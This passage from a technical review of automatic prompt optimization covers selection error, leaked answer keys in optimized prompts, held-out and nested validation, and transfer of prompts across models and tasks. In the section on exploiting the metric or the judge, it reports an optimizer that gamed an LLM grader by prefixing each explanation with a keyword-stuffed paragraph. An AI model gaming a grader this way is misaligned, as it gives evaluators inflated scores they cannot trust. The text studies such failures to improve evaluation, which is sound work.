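The hearsay results show why it helps to count individual answers. GPT-4.1 Mini went from 76% to 96% on validation but had a net gain of only one correct answer out of 49 on the test set, because the new prompt corrected seven answers and made six correct ones wrong. One would expect a near-even split like this if the prompt had changed answers without improving them. On PUPA, by contrast, GPT-4.1 Mini gained ten correct answers and lost none. Some answers change because models are inconsistent, but this effect seems small. Rerunning an unchanged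 prompt on IFBench changed one of 42 answers, while GPT-4o mini's new prompt changed ten.

### A research agent with an answer key in its prompt

In *Reflective Prompt Optimization of a Deep-Research Agent*, Lumer, Sen and colleagues (2026) designed an experiment to separate leakage from selection error. Their agent, built on GPT-5.4, searches a fixed collection of documents and writes a report with citations. The reward, between 0 and 1, depends on whether the answer is correct and the cited sources support it. GEPA optimized the agent's two prompts with 24 training tasks and 24 validation tasks. The test set had 500 tasks on 254 topics, and no topic appeared in more than one of the three sets.

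The average reward on the test set rose from 0.702 to 0.781, a gain of 0.079 (95% interval 0.051 to 0.107). The new prompts did better on 287 tasks and worse on 147. The gain on the validation set was 0.202, more than twice as large.

Nearly half of the winning prompts' text was a list of training questions with their answers. This list did not cause the inflated validation gain, because the validation tasks were on different topics and the list could not have supplied their answers. It did not help on the training questions either. The winning prompts gained 0.090 on these, about as much as on the test set, and the agent gave correct answers no more often than before.

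Selection error explains the difference better. The winning prompts scored 0.093 higher on validation than on the test. GEPA compared seven candidates, and rewards on individual tasks had a standard deviation of about 0.29. If the errors were independent, the best of seven equally good candidates would score about 0.08 too high on 24 tasks. The other 0.030 of the difference comes from the seed prompts, which happened to score lower on validation than on the test.

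When Lumer and colleagues removed the answer list and kept only the general rules, the average reward on 100 test tasks was 0.731, compared with 0.684 for the seed prompts and 0.767 for the full prompts. The difference between the rules alone and the full prompts could be due to chance, so finding leaked answers in an optimized prompt does not show that they raised the score. Reading the prompt is still an easy way to find them, and a program can help. Mitra and Mahmud looked for eight-word sequences shared with their datasets and found only generic phrases, though this check misses answers that the proposer has paraphrased.

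Detailed feedback risks leakage, but the general rules seem to depend on it. In a further experiment, GEPA received only the overall reward, without comments on each aspect of the citations. Validation reward rose by 0.040, but reward on unseen topics fell by 0.021. With the comments, validation reward rose by 0.118 and reward on unseen topics rose by 0.075. Each figure is an average of two runs.

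### Exploiting the metric or the judge

Wahi (2026), in *Optimizing the Score, Losing Sight of the Task*, notes that anyone can read an optimized prompt, but that the effects of a small change in wording can be hard to foresee. *LLM-as-a-Judge Is Not an Oracle* (2026) gives an example in which a language model graded how well agents explained their decisions and overweighted certain keywords. The optimizer rewrote the prompt so that every explanation began with a stock paragraph full of these keywords. The scores rose, although the paragraph added no information.

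The judge was also overfitted. Its developers adjusted its prompt on 15 code repositories until its verdicts matched human labels 80% of the time. On the full set of 54, its verdicts matched only 51.9% of the time. If the 54 include the original 15 and agreement on those stayed the same, agreement on the other 39 was about 41%.

A useful check is to score the final answers with a method that the search did not use. Lumer and colleagues graded 12 test tasks with Claude Opus 4.8 instead of the OpenAI models used during optimization. The gain was 0.129 with Claude and 0.069 with the original judges, so it did not come merely from fitting the prompts to the original judges. Twelve tasks are too few to measure the gain precisely, and two language models may share a weakness, so a person should also read a sample of the answers.

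### Remedies and their costs

The basic remedy is to reserve a test set. The main drawback is that the search cannot use those tasks. Hu and Tang scored the first and last prompts of each search on 64 reserved tasks. This took 128 rollouts, a tenth of the budget for the smallest searches, and removed the bias on average. Individual estimates of the gain were still off by about six points, and measuring a gain of a few points would take several hundred tasks. Stricter rules for accepting a new prompt did not reliably improve the final prompts.

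Repeating the whole search with different random seeds shows how much the result depends on luck in the search. Lumer and colleagues ran theirs three times and obtained test gains of 0.079, 0.130 and 0.112. The difference between the validation and test gains varied much more, from 0.034 to 0.160. The evaluator has to report the average of the runs, because reporting only the one with the best test score would introduce selection error again.

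Topic-separated splits keep facts learned in training from helping on test tasks. Someone has to group the tasks by topic, though. Tasks on the same topic also tend to resemble each other, so 500 tasks on 254 topics carry less information than 500 unrelated ones. The separation made a modest difference for the research agent, which gained 0.112 on new questions about training topics and 0.079 on new topics. Even a topic-separated test set usually comes from the same source as the training tasks, and *TextReg* (2026) warns that a prompt can do well on such a set but fail on harder or related tasks.

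Nested validation makes better use of a small dataset. With 100 tasks, the evaluator can form five groups of 20. She runs the search on four groups, divided into training and validation tasks, tests the result on the fifth, and repeats this until each group has been the test set. This takes five searches instead of one, but every task is used once to test a prompt chosen without it. The average score shows how well the optimizer typically does with 80 tasks, not how good any one prompt is. Its uncertainty is also hard to estimate, because any two searches share most of their data.

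Zhang and colleagues propose a method that needs only one search. The evaluator freezes a shortlist of prompts, takes tasks that the search did not use, and repeatedly splits those tasks into one set for choosing a prompt and one for scoring it. This corrects for the bias from choosing within the shortlist but does not show how another search would have turned out.

Writing fresh tasks after the search protects best against leakage, because the tasks did not exist when the optimizer ran. This takes little work for train problems, which a program can generate, but a lot of work for tasks that an expert must write and check. The new tasks may be easier or harder than the old ones, so the evaluator should also run the seed prompt on them and report the difference.

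### Small test sets for dangerous capabilities

Tests of dangerous capabilities can have so few tasks that splitting them between the search and the final test makes the final result imprecise. Suppose an evaluator has 40 tasks and reserves 20 for the final test. If the model solves half of those 20, the standard error is 11 points. If it solves none, a true success rate of up to 14% is compatible with the result at 95% confidence. Using all 40 tasks in the final test would lower that limit to 7% if the model again solved none, but it would leave no tasks for the search.

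Perez, Kiela and Cho (2021), in *True Few-Shot Learning with Language Models*, criticised studies that claimed to use only a few examples but had chosen their prompts with many more. When they chose prompts with only the few examples, using cross-validation or a measure based on data compression, the results were only slightly better than choosing at random and far worse than choosing with a large held-out set. Cross-validation can give a fairer estimate from a small dataset, but it cannot make up for having too few examples to tell similar prompts apart.

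An evaluator can run the search on related tasks that are less sensitive and easier to produce, and keep all the real tasks for the test. For instance, a search on ordinary programming tasks could find a good prompt for an agent that will be tested on 40 hacking tasks. This avoids selection error and leakage, but the prompt may miss instructions that only the real tasks require. If the evaluator has to search on the real tasks, nested validation is the next best choice, and she can remove item-specific facts from the prompt by hand.

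### Tuning on the tasks to be solved

When the aim is to solve a particular set of tasks, it makes sense to tune on them. Agrawal and colleagues used GEPA to write kernels, small programs that run calculations on a specialised chip. They deliberately let GEPA overfit by putting the same tasks in the training and validation sets. Kernels from a GPT-4o agent that revised each one up to ten times used on average 4.25% of an AMD chip's vector capacity. GEPA raised the average to 30.52%, and the best kernels used up to 70%. On 35 tasks for Nvidia chips, GEPA raised the share of kernels that ran faster than the standard PyTorch version from almost zero to over 20%.

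These gains are real, because a fast and correct kernel is useful however many attempts it took, but they do not show how well GPT-4o would write a new kernel with the same prompt. A single GEPA prompt used for all the AMD tasks reached 26.85%, but GEPA had developed it on those tasks, so this score does not estimate performance on new kernels either.

The same reasoning applies to some tests of dangerous capabilities. A person who needs only one working result, and can tell when an attempt has succeeded, can search on the task itself. An evaluator may therefore do the same and report which tasks the search solved. The search fairly imitates that person's efforts only if the person would have access to the same feedback. If the optimizer learned from a hidden answer key or an expert's comments, the evaluator also has to account for that help.

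## Transfer to other models, versions and tasks

A clean test set measures how well an optimized prompt works on new tasks of the same kind with the same model. Evaluators often want to use the prompt more widely, such as on a second model, a new version of the same model, or harder tasks than those used in the search.

### What can carry over

An optimized prompt usually mixes different kinds of instructions. For the train problems, "Give the answer in minutes" describes the task, so it should help any model that tends to answer in hours. "Convert both times to minutes since midnight, then subtract" describes a procedure, so it should help any model that can follow it and does not already work that way. But the search may also have added "Do not restate the question" because one model kept running out of space. A model that doesn't run out of space gains nothing from this instruction, and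 might do worse if restating the question helped it read the times correctly.

In *A Framework for Prompt Optimization and Translation Across Foundation Models*, Venkataraman, Nikolakopoulos and colleagues (2026) similarly divide prompts that extract details such as screen size from product listings. They found that definitions and labelling rules transferred reliably between models, while output formats and provider-specific conventions needed changes. Their method therefore keeps the definitions and rules fixed and searches only over the formats and conventions.

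On a dataset of 128,000 labelled examples, Amazon's Nova Lite had an F1 score of 75.1% with a standard prompt, 76.5% with the automatically adapted prompt and 76.6% with an expert's version. For the larger Nova Premier, adaptation raised F1 only from 77.5% to 77.9%. Most of the performance came from the part of the prompt that all the models shared. But the method never rewrites the task rules, so these results do not show whether some models would have done better with different ones.

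### From one model to another

Wang, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *PromptBridge*, define a transfer gap. Let $S_T(p)$ be the target model's score with prompt $p$, let $p_T$ be the best prompt for the target and $p_S$ the best prompt for the source model. The gap is

$$\Delta = S_T(p_S) - S_T(p_T)$$

A prompt with a negative gap can still be useful, because it may beat the seed prompt without matching the target's own best prompt. In practice, the gap can also be positive, because a search only approximates $p_T$.

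Agrawal and colleagues took the prompts that GEPA had written for Qwen3 8B and ran them unchanged on GPT-4.1 Mini, a stronger model from another company:

| Benchmark | GPT-4.1 Mini with seed prompts | With Qwen3 8B's prompts | With its own GEPA prompts | Share of the gain kept |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| HotpotQA | 38.00 | 65.67 | 69.00 | 89% |
| HoVer | 46.33 | 54.67 | 51.67 | 156% |
| PUPA | 78.57 | 90.05 | 94.47 | 72% |
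| IFBench | 47.79 | 49.83 | 52.72 | 41% |
| AIME-2025 | 49.33 | 52.67 | 59.33 | 33% |
| LiveBench-Math | 58.20 | 59.31 | 64.13 | 19% |
| **Average** | 53.03 | 62.03 | 65.22 | 74% |

The transferred prompts raised scores by 9.00 points on average, compared with 12.19 for direct optimization. They also beat the prompts that TextGrad and MIPROv2 optimized on GPT-4.1 Mini itself, which raised scores by 6.11 and 5.64 points.

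The borrowed prompts kept 91% of the gain from direct optimization on HotpotQA, HoVer and PUPA combined, but only 31% on the other three benchmarks. The first three use pipelines in which each module has an unusual job, such as writing a query for whatever the first search missed, and explaining that job helps any model. Math problems need less explanation, so more of the gain there may depend on how a particular model reasons. However, the gains on the other three benchmarks are small, and the one on AIME-2025 amounts to five of 150 answers.

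Transfer was less reliable in *Benchmarking Prompt Optimization of Large Language Models With Chess*, which tested prompts optimized for seven of its eight models on each of the other models. Of the 49 pairs, 31 did better than the target model's seed prompt, 16 did worse and two did the same. Seven of the improvements came from the prompt optimized for Jev, a weak model that picks its answer from the list of legal moves. Without that prompt, 24 pairs improved and 16 got worse.

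Jev's prompt helped all seven other models, by 0.18 to 3.10 points. DeepSeek V4 Pro gained the most, rising from 14.5% to 17.6%, above the 16.3% it had reached with its own best optimizer. The prompt for Gemini 3.5 Flash Lite had produced the largest gain on its own model, but it lowered the scores of five of the other seven. This may be because Jev cannot give an illegal or badly formatted move, so a prompt could raise its score only by improving its choice of moves. With the seed prompt, 4.9% of Flash Lite's attempts were illegal or unreadable, so a prompt could also raise its score by fixing the output. The study did not test this explanation.

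The researchers chose each source prompt because it scored highest in a single run on the test puzzles, then measured transfer on the same puzzles. This introduces some selection error, and a prompt that happened to suit those puzzles with one model may also suit them with another. The significance tests compare repeated runs and don't account for the choice of puzzles. Claude Haiku 4.5 gave identical answers in every run, so any gain on it counts as significant, however small.

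The two results are compatible because the seed prompts in the GEPA experiment left out a lot that any model needed to know, while most of the chess models had little to gain from any prompt. When the possible gain is small, even a slight mismatch can turn an improvement into a loss.

Optimized prompts may transfer unevenly partly because two models can agree on an answer while relying on different parts of the text. In *Surrogate Fidelity*, which did not test optimized prompts, Chlenski, Carmichael and colleagues (2026) gave 11 models from the Llama, Qwen, GPT and Gemini families the same yes-or-no reading questions. They removed one sentence at a time from the input and measured how much each model's confidence changed. For a typical pair of models, the squared correlation was 0.72 for confidence in the answers but only 0.45 for the effects of removing sentences. Rewriting one sentence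 of a prompt may therefore help one model and not the other.

Evidence on whether prompts transfer between related models is mixed. *Prompt-Model Interaction Reaches the Fixed Points* (2026) cites earlier work in which the best prompt templates failed to transfer even within a model family. It also cites a score of 0.238 for agreement among models' rankings of prompts, where 0 means no agreement and 1 means identical rankings. But in *S2LPP*, Cheng, Li and colleagues found that models of different sizes preferred similar prompts on question answering and inference tasks, and they use a small model to choose prompts for a larger one. Likewise, Gao and colleagues found that their prompt for Qwen3 4B also improved a Qwen3 model with 30 billion parameters. A small model may well identify a good prompt for a larger model in the same family, even if it doesn't find the best one.

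### From one version to the next

A new version of a model can differ from the old one as much as a competitor's model does. Wang and colleagues studied the switch from GPT-4o to o3, a later OpenAI model that reasons before it answers. On HumanEval, a set of short programming problems, o3 scored 92.3% with GPT-4o's prompt and 98.4% with a prompt optimized for o3.

That gap of about six points mainly shows that o3 benefited from optimization, because the researchers describe GPT-4o's prompt in this test as equivalent to a default prompt. It is weaker evidence of outdated prompts than it looks, since it doesn't show that tuning for GPT-4o did harm. The researchers also report 68.70% on Llama 3.1 70B for both GPT-5's best prompt and GPT-4o's, so it is unclear which prompt produced that score.

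In their tests with agents, a prompt improved by search raised GPT-4o's score on Terminal-Bench, a set of command-line tasks, from 15% to 18.75%. The same prompt gave o3 no improvement over the default. The percentages are consistent with a set of 80 tasks, in which case GPT-4o gained only three tasks.

On TravelPlanner, an agent has to plan a trip within constraints such as a budget. Prompts optimized for GPT-4o raised the share of cases in which o3 delivered a plan from 58.9% with the default prompts to 82.8%, and the share of hard constraints it met from 12.1% to 28.8%. The share of plans that met every requirement fell from 1.67% to 0.56%, but that is a change from three plans in 180 to one, which is too few to show a difference.

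PromptBridge is another method for adapting old prompts. It first optimizes prompts for the old and new models on a set of calibration tasks. GPT-5 then compares each pair of prompts, describes how the new model's prompts differ from the old model's, and applies those changes to prompts for other tasks. Across five programming benchmarks, o3 averaged 63.5% with the old prompt, 69.0% with the adapted one and 69.8% with prompts optimized for it directly. Adaptation seems to recover most of the gain from direct optimization, but calibration also requires prompt searches, so the method is worthwhile only for someone with many prompts to move.

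Instructions written for an older model can be useless or harmful with a newer one. OpenAI's *GPT-5.5 prompting guide* explains that prompts for earlier models often spell out every step because those models needed help staying on track. With GPT-5.5, the same detail can add noise, narrow the model's search for a solution or make its answers mechanical. For example, an instruction to check the arithmetic three times might have helped an older model catch errors, but it wastes tokens on a model that already checks its work. An instruction to follow a fixed series of steps can do more damage, since it may rule out a better method that only the new model can use.

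Other instructions become redundant when the model or the service already does what they ask for. OpenAI advises developers to remove the current date from GPT-5.5 prompts, because the model already knows it, and to specify output formats through a separate feature of the service. OpenAI describes GPT-6 Astra as filling routine gaps in its instructions from context, which should make some detailed guidance unnecessary. OpenAI's *Upgrading to GPT-5.6 Sol* recommends against general phrases such as "think step by step". Adding that phrase accounted for most of the gain in several older experiments. These guides offer a developer's advice, not measurements, but they are consistent with the small gains that reasoning models show when prompted to reason.

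Soft prompts become outdated faster than written ones. Zhao, Gao and colleagues note in *Don't Start Over* that soft prompts become obsolete when the underlying model changes.

A new model version can also have different default settings. GPT-5.6 defaults to medium reasoning, while GPT-5.4 commonly defaulted to none. An evaluator who changes only the model's name could mistake the effect of extra reasoning for better transfer of the prompt. OpenAI recommends running the old prompt on the old model and then on the new one, with the same reasoning setting, before editing the prompt only to fix failures that these runs reveal.

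### Harder and shifted tasks

A prompt can also fail when the model stays the same and the tasks change. Suppose all the train problems in the search involve journeys of less than an hour, and the optimizer finds this rule: "Subtract the departure minutes from the arrival minutes, and add 60 if the result is negative." This rule gives the correct answer of 30 minutes for a journey from 9:50 to 10:20 and would pass a test on similar journeys. But for a journey from 9:50 to 12:20, it gives 30 minutes instead of 150.

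*TextReg* calls this distributional overfitting and attributes it to prompts that grow longer while their rules become narrower. In a counting task, "List each item in the input one by one before producing the final count" applies to every question. A rule that tomatoes count as vegetables applies to very few. The paper combines length and narrowness in one measure:

$$\mathcal{I}(p) = |p|_{\text{tok}}\,\big(1-\bar{s}(p)\big)$$

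Here $|p|_{\text{tok}}$ is the prompt's length in tokens, and $\bar{s}(p)$ is the average share of inputs to which its rules apply. A prompt of 200 tokens whose rules apply to 90% of inputs scores 20, and one of 800 tokens whose rules apply to 40% scores 480. The optimizer never calculates this number, because nobody knows the true share for each rule. It controls length and narrowness in three steps:

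1. **Filter the criticism.** A language model sorts each proposed correction into general rules, patches for particular cases and changes of style. Only general rules go forward. A record of earlier corrections helps here, since a rule that keeps coming up is more likely to be general.
2. **Inspect the new prompt.** The optimizer compares it with the previous version. If it has grown too much, or if a language model judges its rules to be narrower, the optimizer writes advice to shorten or generalize it.
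3. **Guide the next rewrite.** The proposer has to make the correction the task requires, but chooses the shorter or broader wording where it can.

The tests used prompts optimized on puzzles with three objects and measured them on puzzles with five and seven. One kind of puzzle asks for the order of the objects, and the other asks who holds which object after a series of swaps. Prompts optimized on GSM8K faced two other sets of arithmetic problems, SVAMP and MultiArith. The table gives the average accuracy of four small open models:

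| Test tasks | Chain of thought, no search (%) | TextGrad (%) | REVOLVE (%) | TextReg (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordering, 5 objects | 55.2 | 49.8 | 51.8 | 56.9 |
| Ordering, 7 objects | 49.3 | 46.1 | 46.4 | 51.5 |
| Swaps, 5 objects | 56.5 | 59.4 | 62.3 | 68.4 |
| Swaps, 7 objects | 52.0 | 57.7 | 58.8 | 64.1 |
| SVAMP | 87.4 | 84.5 | 86.2 | 87.0 |
| MultiArith | 95.6 | 93.3 | 95.3 | 95.7 |
| **Average** | 66.0 | 65.1 | 66.8 | 70.6 |

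REVOLVE is a variant of TextGrad that also tracks how answers change during the search. On these shifted tasks, TextGrad's prompts did slightly worse on average than a plain chain-of-thought prompt, so its search no longer helped. TextReg's average lead over chain of thought comes almost entirely from the swap puzzles, where it gained about 12 points. It made no difference on arithmetic. Each optimizer's figures are averages over four separate searches, which makes them more reliable than most in this field.

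However, the experiment changes both the model and the difficulty of the puzzles. The searches ran on Qwen2.5 7B, which is not one of the four test models, so some of TextGrad's losses may come from the change of model rather than the harder puzzles. Phi-3.5 Mini had the largest losses. It scored 86.8% on MultiArith with TextGrad's prompts, compared with 97.0% with chain of thought, while the other three models stayed within about a point of their chain-of-thought scores.

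General advice also transferred better than notes on particular problem types in experiments by Gao and colleagues. Their think-aloud prompt for Qwen3 4B, which came from two AIME 2024 problems, raised accuracy from 54.4% to 62.2% on AIME 2026 and from 40.7% to 45.4% on the November 2025 round of HMMT, another mathematics competition. GEPA's prompt from the same two problems contained such notes, for example on line segments of length one between the axes, and barely changed either score.

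Specific knowledge is useful when later tasks need it, as in the pipelines above, but it is riskier when it comes from one set of tasks and is tested on another. Wang and colleagues ran GEPA on one collection of programming problems and used the resulting prompt on others. Llama 3.1 70B scored 36.0% on HumanEval with this prompt, compared with 68.7% with the unadapted prompt. The same procedure raised o3's score from 92.3% to 97.0%.

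### From chess puzzles to games

A benchmark often stands in for a wider ability, and the chess experiments also tested whether better puzzle scores led to better play. The three strongest models that had gained significantly on puzzles each played the chess engine Stockfish from ten starting positions, three times per position. Each game lasted at most ten moves by the model. For every legal move the model played, the researchers recorded its regret, which is how much worse Stockfish rated it than the best available move, in hundredths of a pawn.

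| Model | Mean regret: seed | Mean regret: optimized | Median regret: seed | Median regret: optimized | Checkmated in 30 games: seed | Checkmated in 30 games: optimized |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.5 Flash Lite | 56 | 53 | 8 | 8 | 0 | 0 |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | 4,608 | 4,517 | 47 | 33 | 9 | 6 |
| Qwen3.8 27B | 7,094 | 7,030 | 71 | 48 | 14 | 9 |

None of the reductions in mean regret was significant. For DeepSeek and Qwen, a few catastrophic moves probably account for most of the mean, which makes modest improvements hard to detect. Their median regret and number of losses by checkmate both fell, so the prompts may have helped a little, but with 30 games per prompt the difference in losses could be chance.

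Weak transfer is plausible here. Advice to look for checks and captures is usually right in a puzzle, because there is always a winning or saving move to find. Most positions in a game have no such move, so a player who follows the same advice may start an attack that fails. An evaluator who tunes a prompt on isolated hacking exercises could face the same problem when measuring how well an agent handles a whole network.

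### Comparing models fairly

Because transfer is partial, a comparison that gives every model the same optimized prompt tends to favour the model on which the search ran. The averages from Agrawal and colleagues show the size of this effect for one pair:

| Prompts used | Qwen3 8B | GPT-4.1 Mini | GPT-4.1 Mini's lead |
|---|---|---|---|
| Seed prompts for both | 45.23 | 53.03 | 7.80 |
| Qwen3 8B's prompts for both | 54.85 | 62.03 | 7.18 |
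| Each model's own prompts | 54.85 | 65.22 | 10.37 |

Using prompts optimized for Qwen3 8B on both models reduces GPT-4.1 Mini's lead by about three points, which could change the ranking of two models of similar strength. The same bias affects measurements of progress. A prompt refined on last year's model may understate this year's improvement, and optimizing a new prompt only for the new model would overstate it.

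Separate optimization removes this advantage only if each model gets an equal chance to improve. The evaluator needs to use the same seed prompt, tasks, feedback and number of candidates for every model. She also has to decide whether an equal budget means equal rollouts or equal spending. Muse Spark 1.2 cost about ten times as much per chess move as Gemini 3.5 Flash Lite, so equal spending would have given Flash Lite about ten times as many rollouts. Equal rollouts seem fairer for comparing what the models can do, and equal spending for choosing a product.

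Models can easily end up with slightly unequal optimization. The chess study, for example, used each optimizer's recommended settings without equalizing their budgets, and SIMBA could not run on Jev, so Jev's best result comes from five optimizers while the other models had six. Gemini 3.5 Flash was the proposer for every model, and it may predict the behavior of Flash Lite, a model from its own family, better than that of the others, which might have contributed to Flash Lite's large gain. Identical settings can also help one model and hurt another. Merging candidates in GEPA helped GPT-4.1 Mini but hurt Qwen3 8B.

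Sharing candidates between models reduces some of these problems. After the separate searches, the evaluator can pool the winning prompts, run every model with every prompt on the validation tasks, and choose the best prompt for each model. With eight models, this takes 64 validation runs. A model whose own search was unlucky can then use a prompt from another search, as DeepSeek could have done with Jev's. The final scores still have to come from test tasks that were not used in any of the searches or in choosing from the pool.

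## Best-case and typical scores

By optimizing a prompt for each model, an evaluator can compare the models at their best, but few users write prompts that good. To find out how well a model will perform for other users, the evaluator has to test it with many prompts and look at the distribution of scores.

### A distribution over prompts

Polo, Xu and colleagues (2024), in *Efficient multi-prompt evaluation of LLMs*, define this spread for $I$ prompts and $J$ tasks. Let $Y_{ij}$ be 1 if the model solves task $j$ with prompt $i$, and 0 otherwise. The score of prompt $i$, the distribution of scores and its quantiles are then

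$$S_i = \frac{1}{J}\sum_{j=1}^{J} Y_{ij}, \qquad F(x) = \frac{\#\{i : S_i \le x\}}{I}, \qquad Q(q) = \min\{x : F(x)\ge q\}$$

$F(x)$ is the share of prompts that score $x$ or less. $Q(0.5)$ is the median score, and at most one prompt in 20 scores higher than $Q(0.95)$. The following example is invented and assumes enough training problems that sampling error doesn't matter.

| Prompt | Model A (%) | Model B (%) |
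|---|---|---|
| "How long is the journey?" | 45 | 66 |
| "Answer with a number only." | 40 | 64 |
| "Give the journey time in minutes." | 55 | 71 |
| "Work step by step, then give the minutes." | 62 | 74 |
| "Convert both times to minutes since midnight, then subtract." | 88 | 75 |
| **Maximum** | 88 | 75 |
| **Mean** | 58 | 70 |
| **Median** | 55 | 71 |
| **Minimum** | 40 | 64 |

A best-case score is a model's score with the best prompt found in a stated search. A typical score is the mean or median over prompts that ordinary users might write. Model A's best-case score of 88% is 13 points higher than model B's, but its mean score is 12 points lower.

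The mean and the maximum both depend on which prompts the evaluator includes. The mean in the table weights the five prompts equally, but if nine in ten users just ask how long the journey is, the score for most users is 45% with A and 66% with B. The maximum rises with the number of prompts. If the prompts' true scores are roughly normal with a standard deviation of three points, the best of 10 is on average 4.6 points above the mean, and the best of 100 is 7.5 points above it. Unlike selection error, this rise also appears on new tasks, because it comes from real differences between the prompts. Maxima from searches of different sizes are therefore hard to compare, whereas a quantile such as $Q(0.95)$ does not keep rising as the pool grows.

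### Which score answers which question

A company that builds one fixed prompt into a product can use the best prompt it finds, so it needs to compare models by their maximum scores. Mizrahi, Kaplan and colleagues recommend this in *State of What Art?* (2024) and advise developers to check the chosen prompt on new tasks. A risk assessment needs the maximum too, because a determined user can try many prompts and keep whichever works. In the example, A is both the better model for the product and the greater risk.

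Chatbot users write their own prompts, so the mean or median score shows what they usually get. A low quantile shows how reliable the chatbot is for people whose wording suits the model badly. Polo and colleagues interpret the 5% quantile as the result for someone unfamiliar with prompting, the median as typical performance and the 95% quantile as what an expert could achieve. But no experts or novices took part in the study. The prompts were mostly automatic variations in wording and format, and a skilled person or an optimizer may write a better prompt than any of them.

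Neither model is stronger overall, because A can do more with the right prompt but B does more with most prompts.

Mizrahi and colleagues also propose a combined score for choosing a model that has to serve many applications:

$$\mathrm{CPS} = \mathrm{Max}\times\big(1-(\mathrm{Max}-\mathrm{Mean})\big)$$

The second factor, saturation, is close to 1 if the average prompt does nearly as well as the best one. In the example, A gets $0.88 \times 0.70 = 0.62$ and B gets $0.75 \times 0.95 = 0.71$. However, a higher maximum can lower the combined score. For two models with a mean of 0.50, one with a maximum of 0.75 gets 0.56, and one with a maximum of 1.00 gets only 0.50. The combined score is therefore unsuitable for estimating risk.

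Reversals like the one in the example also occur with real models. Mizrahi and colleagues wrote about 240 paraphrases for each of ten simple language tasks and ran 16 open models on them. On a task about rhyming words, Falcon 7B and Vicuna 13B tied for the highest maximum score, 0.74, but averaged only 0.17 and 0.15. These models are long out of date. Picking the best of so many prompts on at most 100 tasks also inflates the maximum, but not by enough to explain a gap of nearly 60 points.

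### Estimating the spread cheaply

MMLU has about 14,000 questions, so testing 100 prompts on all of them takes 1.4 million rollouts. Estimating the mean score across prompts takes far fewer. Mizrahi and colleagues did this for four OpenAI models by drawing a random paraphrase for each task and scoring the whole set, which takes no more rollouts than an ordinary evaluation. They repeated this 20 times to reduce the noise. To estimate the maximum, they ran every paraphrase on 10 tasks, the best 100 on another 10, and the best 10 on the remaining tasks.

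Quantiles are harder to estimate, because they require a score for every prompt. PromptEval, the method of Polo and colleagues, predicts most of the results from a small sample:

1. It draws prompt-task pairs at random, so that every prompt and every task appears about equally often.
2. The model runs on these pairs only.
3. PromptEval fits a quality $\theta_i$ for each prompt and a difficulty $\beta_j$ for each task, using the formula below.
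4. For each prompt, it keeps the observed results, fills in the missing ones with predicted probabilities and takes the average.
5. It reads the quantiles off these averages.

$$P(Y_{ij}=1) = \frac{1}{1+e^{-(\theta_i-\beta_j)}}$$

A prompt with $\theta = 1.5$ would have a 73% chance of solving a task of difficulty 0.5 and a 27% chance of solving one of difficulty 2.5. The model comes from educational testing, with prompts in place of students and tasks in place of exam questions. More elaborate versions also use features of the prompt's text, so results for one prompt help predict the score of a similar one.

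On MMLU, PromptEval accurately estimated quantiles over 100 prompts using as many rollouts as it takes to evaluate two prompts. Within one subject, 200 rollouts were often enough to estimate the median, but the extreme quantiles needed more. PromptEval therefore saves the fewest rollouts on the best-case scores that matter most for risk. The formula also assumes that a prompt with a higher $\theta$ is better on every task. Gao and colleagues found that a prompt can help with one AIME problem and hurt with another, and the formula would fit such cases badly.

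Polo and colleagues used the 100 prompts to study 15 open models. The prompt made little difference to scores averaged over all 57 subjects, and Llama 3 70B came first with every prompt. Within a single subject, the best and worst prompts were typically about 10 points apart. Much of that gap could be due to chance. A subject has about 250 questions, and if the prompts' errors have a correlation of 0.75, the best and worst of 100 equally good prompts would still appear nearly eight points apart.

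Later work builds on these measures. *ReliableEval*, by Lior, Habba and colleagues (2025), estimates how many paraphrases an evaluation needs for a meaningful result. As a rough guide, if scores have a standard deviation of five points across prompts, an evaluator needs about $(1.96 \times 5/2)^2 \approx 24$ prompts to estimate the mean score to within two points with 95% confidence. *Evalita-LLM* (2025), a benchmark for Italian, adopts the maximum, average and combined scores. For each prompt, it also reports the highest and lowest scores that any model gets.

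### How much of the spread is real

Some of the spread comes from the scoring method. *Flaw or Artifact?* (Hua, Tang and colleagues, 2025) tested seven models with 12 prompt templates. The conventional method for scoring multiple-choice questions compares the probabilities that the model assigns to the answer options. Scored this way, Gemma 2 9B got anywhere from 25% to 90% on a set of science questions, depending on the template. When the model instead wrote its answers and Gemini 2.0 Flash compared them with the key, the standard deviation across templates fell from 28 points to 0.5. The average correlation between different templates' rankings of four open models rose from 0.30 to 0.92.

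An ordinary program can sometimes replace a language model as judge. On MATH, a set of competition problems, a program that recognises equivalent expressions gave rankings as stable as the judge's. Mizrahi and colleagues scored BIG-Bench tasks by exact match and measured agreement between rankings on a scale from 0 to 1. Agreement was 0.27 to 0.54 on the simple language tasks and 0.63 to 0.87 on BIG-Bench Hard. Formatting may help explain the difference, because every BIG-Bench Hard prompt contained an example of the answer format, but the tasks and the set of models also differed.

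A model's average score can stay stable across prompts even when it gets different questions right. When people graded a sample of the answers from Hua and colleagues, the verdict was the same across all 12 templates on 73% of questions, but on only 52% of those from GPQA. *Same Question, Different Answers* (Faghih, Cheng and colleagues, 2026) found the same pattern with 13 models. Rewording the questions usually changed overall accuracy only a little, but the share of questions that a model got right with some wordings and wrong with others reached more than 23%. Often at least one wording led to a correct answer.

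This matters for a determined user who can recognise a correct answer, since she can reword each question until the model succeeds. The best-case score for her is

$$\frac{1}{J}\sum_{j=1}^{J}\max_i Y_{ij} \;\ge\; \max_i S_i$$

because she can use a different prompt for each task. On multiple-choice questions, this number means little. Someone who guesses blindly 12 times among four options hits the right one 97% of the time. It is more informative for tasks such as programming, where a lucky guess is unlikely and the user can run the program to see whether it works.

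### A common prompt or a separate one for each model

A fixed common prompt makes scores easy to compare and repeat. It also prevents an evaluator from raising one model's score with a trick that works only on that model, and it keeps differences in prompt-search effort from affecting the comparison. The argument for optimized prompts is that a common prompt may suit some models badly and understate their ability, as the changes in ranking on HELM suggest.

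A common prompt can also bias scores. *One prompt is not enough* found that the published scores of the BGE embedding models were near the bottom of the range across prompts on three tasks, while Qwen3's published score on a search task was in the upper part. Mizrahi and colleagues found that, with the four OpenAI models, the benchmark's original instruction beat the average paraphrase in 72.5% of cases, but the best paraphrase significantly beat the original in 26 of 40 cases. The original instruction therefore tended to overstate typical performance and understate the best case.

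One compromise is to run every model with the same pool of prompts and report each model's median score and a high quantile. Evaluators should also describe the pool, because its contents determine what the spread in scores means. *What Single-Prompt Accuracy Misses* (2026) uses five variants for reasoning questions, including one with three worked examples and one that asks for step-by-step reasoning, so the spread reflects differences in technique as well as wording.

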